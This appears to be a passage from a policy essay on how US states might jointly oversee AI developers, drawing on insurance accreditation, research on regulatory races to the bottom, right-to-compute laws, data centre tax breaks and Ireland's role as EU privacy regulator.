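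Once a state's insurance department is accredited, other states rely on its work. If an insurer is licensed in thirty states, its home state normally examines its finances and the other twenty-nine accept the result. They could insist on their own examinations if the home state lost its accreditation, so insurers based there have a strong reason to lobby for the department to be adequately funded. Congress strengthened this arrangement in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. If an accredited home state lets an insurer count its reinsurance (insurance that it buys for itself) towards its financial strength, other states must allow it too.

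All fifty states are now accredited, but the process took years. In 1993, GAO found fundamental problems with the programme, including standards that were too general. The same year, the association suspended New York's accreditation because its legislature had not passed the required laws. New York remained unaccredited for years, probably because it was too large a market for other states to shun its insurers. Accreditation doesn't guarantee good results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, life insurers owned by AIG were supervised by state regulators but still took risks in securities lending, and those risks led to billions of dollars in losses.

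The association's work on AI carries much less force. In December 2023 it adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which a state's regulator can issue without waiting for the legislature. In the bulletin, the regulator reminds insurers that existing law covers decisions made with AI and asks them to keep a written programme for managing AI systems, including software they buy from others. The bulletin also lists the records an examiner may ask for, which helps a department that has never examined an AI system.

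About half the states had adopted the bulletin by late 2025. Colorado and New York had written their own rules or guidance. A state can decline the bulletin without losing its accreditation or being penalised by other states, which is probably much of the reason only about half have adopted it. Even with the bulletin, someone has to test a particular model to find out whether it is unfair. In 2025 the association began drafting a shared evaluation tool for examiners.

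States could build a similar body for AI oversight and require each accredited state to run drills and name its specialists as well as adopt matching laws. Congress could then give states a reason to seek accreditation, as it did for reinsurance, by barring other states from demanding a second incident report when a developer has already filed one with an accredited state. The accredited state would have to share the report so that the others still get the information.

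The insurance model's home-state rule would work badly for AI because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so one office would be responsible for nearly all of them. Insurers have home states all over the country, which spreads the work and lets many departments build expertise. Assigning each AI developer to a small team from several accredited states would also spread the work, and would give officials from smaller states practice at reading the reports.

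## Checking for a race to the bottom

States can have matching rules on paper and still weaken them in practice if they compete for the companies they regulate. A race to the bottom happens when this competition leaves every state with less protection than it would have chosen alone. The argument that states will end up there depends on five claims:

- Companies can move their business to another state.
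- They move partly to escape strict rules.
- State officials know this, or at least believe it.
- The officials respond by weakening the rules or enforcing them less.
- Every state ends up worse off.

Suppose two states want the same factory, worth $10 million to either. The company will choose whichever state has the looser safety rule, but a looser rule would cause $4 million worth of extra injuries among the factory's workers and neighbours. If neither state relaxes its rule, each has an even chance of getting the factory, worth $5 million on average. If only one does, that state gains $6 million and the other gains nothing. If both do, each has an even chance of gaining $6 million, worth $3 million on average. Each state does better by relaxing its rule, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did.

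This calculation leaves out the company's savings. If the looser rule saves the company $7 million, the country as a whole gains, even though both states do worse. If the rule saves only $1 million, the country loses too. Much of the academic dispute is about which outcome is more common.

### The case for competition

Competition between shops usually benefits the public. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, Revesz (1997) asks why competition between states should be different, since a state in effect sells companies the right to locate there.

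The main model behind this view comes from *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988), which studied local governments that compete for investment by setting a tax on capital and a limit on pollution. In the model, investment can move freely but workers can't. More investment raises wages, so a stricter pollution limit lowers residents' pay.

If a stricter pollution limit would reduce each worker's pay by $50 a year, residents should accept it only if they value the cleaner air at more than $50. If the government doesn't tax capital beyond the cost of the services that capital uses, the lost pay is also the full cost to the country, so the limit that local voters prefer is the best one for everybody.

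The result can fail if residents have different interests, if pollution crosses borders or if the government taxes investment more heavily. With a heavier tax, each new factory brings in extra revenue, so the government relaxes the limit too far to attract it. Revesz points out that, conversely, a government that subsidises a factory loses money on it, so it has a reason to make the limit too strict.

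Revesz also argues that a federal minimum standard can't end harmful competition. If federal law makes a state tighten its pollution rules, the state can relax worker safety rules to keep the same companies. If federal law covers worker safety too, the state can cut taxes and public services instead. A federal minimum standard for AI safety could lead states to offer larger tax breaks. That might still be an improvement, since a tax break probably does less damage than an ignored warning about a dangerous model.

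Kirsten Engel, a law professor, replied in 1997 that states don't behave like well-informed sellers. Most studies at the time had found that environmental rules had little effect on where companies located, but many of the state officials Engel surveyed said fear of losing industry influenced their decisions. A state that weakens a rule to keep a company that would have stayed anyway gets nothing in return. Revesz defended his position against Engel and three other critics the same year.

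Engel's point seems especially relevant to AI, because officials with no specialists may struggle to tell a serious threat to leave from a bluff. The Oates and Schwab model offers little reassurance about frontier AI models, whose dangers cross state borders. It applies much better to a data centre's noise and water use.

### How a large market can pull standards up

The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite of a race to the bottom, which he called the California effect. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet that market's standards. Vogel and Kagan explain in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2002) that the company then has reason to want the same standards at home, because it can sell one product everywhere and rivals that haven't adapted will face higher costs.

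Car emissions are the standard example. Perkins and Neumayer (2010) write in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* that German carmakers already built cleaner cars for the American market when Germany pressed for stricter European rules in the 1980s. Their own study found that developing countries tended to have stricter emission standards if they exported cars and parts to countries with strict ones.

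The effect may not extend far beyond products. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined what each state's pollution controls cost from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states. This makes sense because a company can run a clean factory in California and a dirtier one elsewhere, but it saves money by designing one car for both.

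Like carmakers, AI developers offer the same model in every state. But a company can easily vary some chatbot features by state, such as age checks or time limits. California's rules are therefore more likely to raise standards elsewhere when they affect how a company trains and tests a model than when they affect settings it can turn off for users in other states.

Vogel and Kagan contrast this with the Delaware effect. A company can incorporate in any state without moving its staff, so states loosened their corporate laws to attract incorporation fees, and Delaware won. States still compete for incorporations. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024 after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package. The next year, Delaware made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals that involve a controlling shareholder.

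### The evidence from environmental enforcement

Researchers have tested the race argument most thoroughly on environmental law, where states run many programmes under federal standards. In a survey of state clean air programmes published in 2001, the political scientist Matthew Potoski found that a substantial number of states went beyond the federal standards. They seemed to be responding to what their citizens wanted rather than to economic pressure.

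A strict standard does little if nobody enforces it, so other researchers looked at enforcement. If states are racing to the bottom, we would expect a state to relax enforcement when it is stricter than its competitors, but not to tighten it when it is more lenient. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found this pattern in how states enforced surface mining rules.

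*Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky 2007) examined state enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste laws from 1985 to 2000 and did not find a race to the bottom. States clearly responded to the states they competed with for investment, but they followed stricter competitors as well as more lenient ones. *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky 2007) tested whether some kinds of state were more vulnerable to this competition. It found modest evidence that states with small economies responded more to their competitors. Slow growth, mobile industries and heavy pollution made no consistent difference.

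Konisky also surveyed the officials and reported in *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* that they were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. That supports the claim that officials worry about companies leaving, though it doesn't show that they are right to worry.

Later work points more towards a race to the bottom. *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods, 2021) studied state laws that stop environmental agencies from setting stricter limits than federal law requires. These laws spread partly through competition over policy, mostly between neighbouring states, and partly through competition over costs, mostly among a wider group of economic peers. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, by Konisky and Woods, examined 35 years of mining and air pollution enforcement and found the one-sided pattern that Konisky had not found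 in 2007. In mining, the pattern was stronger under Republican presidents.

It is less clear whether devolution itself makes a race worse. Konisky's review describes a 2003 study by Arik Levinson, which tested whether competition increased in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration gave states more control over environmental policy. Levinson found no convincing evidence that it did.

*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) reviewed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and banking, and concluded that companies rarely move because of regulation in places where governments are also setting rules to attract them. This is compatible with the newer enforcement findings if officials fear that companies will leave, even though they seldom do. The enforcement studies don't measure how many people became ill or got hurt as a result, so they are better evidence that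 states compete than that residents suffer much from it.

The most useful finding for AI oversight is that enforcement varied even though every state had to meet federal standards. A federal minimum standard would stop a state from repealing its incident-reporting rule, but the state could still fail to read the reports.

### Which AI rules a company can escape

A developer can escape a state's rule by moving its work elsewhere if the rule applies only where it trains a model or builds a data centre, but not if the rule covers any model offered to the state's residents.

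| Measure | What connects the company to the state | Can the company escape by moving? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws' rules on safety frameworks and incidents | Mainly offering models there | No, unless it also stops serving the state |
| Whistleblower protections | Employing people there | Probably, for the staff it moves |
| Limits on training or on data centres | Having computers there | Yes, most easily before it builds |
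| Data centre tax breaks | Having computers there | It can take a better offer elsewhere |
| "Right to compute" laws | Owning or using computers there | It can choose a state that has one |
| Regulatory sandboxes | Serving customers there | No, but it can choose where to start |

Frontier AI laws are hard to escape by moving because they define a developer by the size of its training runs and its revenue, wherever it is based. A company could stop serving a state, but it would lose far too many customers by leaving California. Leaving a small state is easier. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi rather than comply with the state's age-verification law, which it said was too costly for a small company.

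Officials may still care where a developer has its offices, because the jobs and taxes are there. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if opposition to the company's restructuring continued, though OpenAI said it had no plans to go. When Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the state's agreement with the company the next month, he listed its commitment to stay in California among the concessions. Location was therefore part of the bargain, though this doesn't show that the state gave up any safety protection in return.

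States have both loosened and tightened their frontier AI laws. New York cut its penalties to match California's scale, while Illinois added audits and, according to ABC News, passed its bill almost unanimously. In September 2026, California adopted what its governor's office called the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News's *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). These changes look more like states copying and adding to each other's laws than a race to the bottom.

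Other states have weakened or dropped AI proposals, but competition isn't the only possible reason. Virginia legislators held back on AI bills in 2026 partly because of federal threats to withhold broadband money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). If every state gave in to such threats, the result could look like a race to the bottom even though no state was trying to attract another's companies.

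**"Right to compute" laws** limit how a state or its cities can regulate computing. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires restrictions that infringe residents' rights to own or use computing resources lawfully to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. The act counts software, algorithms and machine learning as computing resources, so a company might use it to challenge rules about AI models as well as data centres. It allows restrictions that prevent fraud, harmful deepfakes or nuisances from data centres, among other things.

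The act also makes anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure write a risk management policy, though only after deploying the system. An earlier version required a way to shut the system down, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. Arizona's law only stops local governments from restricting people's use of computing power at home.

Some supporters openly describe these laws as a way to compete with other states. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* argues that states that send a stable "pro-innovation" signal will attract more data centres and jobs. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) recommends Montana's law as a model, along with a New Hampshire proposal and an Idaho bill to prohibit AI-specific regulation. But the preamble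 to Montana's act discusses growth, constitutional rights and rivalry with hostile nations, not competition with other states.

Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that New Hampshire, Ohio and South Dakota were considering similar laws, while a measure in Idaho had failed in committee. If these laws spread mainly among states that compete for the same data centres, that would be some evidence of a race to the bottom.

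Data centre tax breaks fit the race argument best, because a company can put a new data centre in many places and use it from anywhere. In 2009 Microsoft moved its Azure cloud service out of a data centre in Washington State before the commercial launch, citing a change in local tax law. The next year, the state created a tax exemption for data centres. Moving is much harder once a company has spent billions of dollars on a building, so a state should set its safety conditions before construction and avoid tax breaks that the company can renegotiate later.

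At least 36 states had tax breaks for data centres by 2025. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment that received the state's exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. The exemption saved companies about $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Tax breaks reduce the money available for oversight, though they don't directly weaken safety rules. Eight AI specialists would cost $1.6 million a year, and Virginia's exemption was worth about 580 times that.

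Regulatory sandboxes, which relax rules while companies test products, are harder to classify. Utah has one, and Texas's 2025 AI law created another that lets companies test systems for up to 36 months. A Utah waiver doesn't let a company ignore Nevada's rules when it treats patients in Nevada, so most of the risk stays with people in the state that granted the waiver. Other states can also learn from the results. But states could compete to offer the longest waivers with the fewest checks. A state can reduce that danger by publishing what it waived, how many people used the product and what went wrong.

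### Ireland as privacy regulator for the EU

Ireland is a test case for having one lightly resourced regulator act for the whole EU. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, a company operating in several EU countries deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main EU base. Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most of the largest cases.

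In 2014, Ireland's data protection commission had about 30 staff and a budget of less than €2 million. Critics called it slow and lenient. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, an advocacy group, reported in 2021 that 98% of the 164 major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The same year, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR properly.

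Other countries' regulators also found the Irish regulator's proposed penalties too low. It had suggested fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for not telling users enough about how it used their data. The European Data Protection Board, which represents all the national regulators, intervened, and the final fine was €225 million. In 2023 the board made Ireland fine Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States, although Ireland had proposed no fine.

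Helen Dixon, then the commissioner, replied that the cases were complex and that rushed decisions might not survive in court. The regulator also said it had concluded about two-thirds of the cross-border complaints it led by the end of 2021. Both sides' figures could be accurate, because many complaints end in a settlement without the formal decision that a major case needs. The regulator's defenders can also point to its budget, which had grown to about €28 million by 2024, and to the roughly €4 billion in fines it had imposed by 2025, more than any other EU regulator. Companies had paid less than 1% of those fines, largely because they were appealing.

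Ireland's Data Protection Commission can also act quickly. In August 2024 it went to the High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and within days X agreed to suspend the practice.

This record doesn't prove that Ireland was racing to the bottom. Most of these companies came before 2018 for reasons including low taxes and an English-speaking workforce, so they probably didn't come to escape the GDPR. It is also hard to tell whether the Irish regulator was reluctant to act or lacked the staff. But people in the other EU countries depended on a regulator whose budget only Ireland controlled, and Ireland had a lot to lose if these companies left.

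American states would face a similar problem if they let one state supervise a developer for all of them. The other states should share the cost and be able to overrule a weak decision, as the European board has done. They should also set deadlines from the start. The EU agreed only in late 2025 to a general 15-month limit on cross-border privacy investigations, with extensions for the most complex ones.

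### Signs of a race that an evaluator can track

An evaluator should look at what agencies do as well as what the law says, and check for other explanations before blaming competition.

| Warning sign | What to record | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer inspections | Inspections and investigations per covered company each year | Better compliance, or fewer but larger cases |
| Staff cuts | Specialist posts filled, as well as posts funded | A deficit that affects every agency |
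| Exemptions after relocation threats | Dates of the threat and the exemption, and who asked for it | The state had already planned the exemption |
| Smaller penalties | Penalties for similar violations, as a share of the maximum | Weaker evidence or prompt self-reporting |
| Slower responses | Days between an incident report and the first follow-up question | A sudden rise in reports |
| Abandoned bills | Sponsors' reasons and companies' lobbying | Constitutional problems or federal threats |

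Comparing states over time can help explain why a state's enforcement has fallen. Suppose a state opens 12 investigations a year for every 100 companies covered by its chatbot law, while the states it competes with open 8. If its rate then falls towards 8, it may be responding to competition, or the 12 may have reflected an unusually busy year. The evidence for a race is stronger if several strict states lower their rates while lenient states don't raise theirs.

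This test won't work well for frontier developers because there are so few of them. With five companies, one extra investigation raises the rate by 20 percentage points. Response times and the quality of follow-up questions would be more informative.

An evaluator should also check whether a threat to leave is believable. A company choosing a site for its next data centre can easily go elsewhere, but a developer that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin would still have to file the same incident reports with California. If California relaxed its reporting rule to keep that developer, it would be giving up protection only to save local jobs.

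New York and Illinois should start recording these figures when their frontier AI laws take effect in January 2027. Without a first-year baseline, nobody will be able to tell later whether enforcement has weakened or was always weak.
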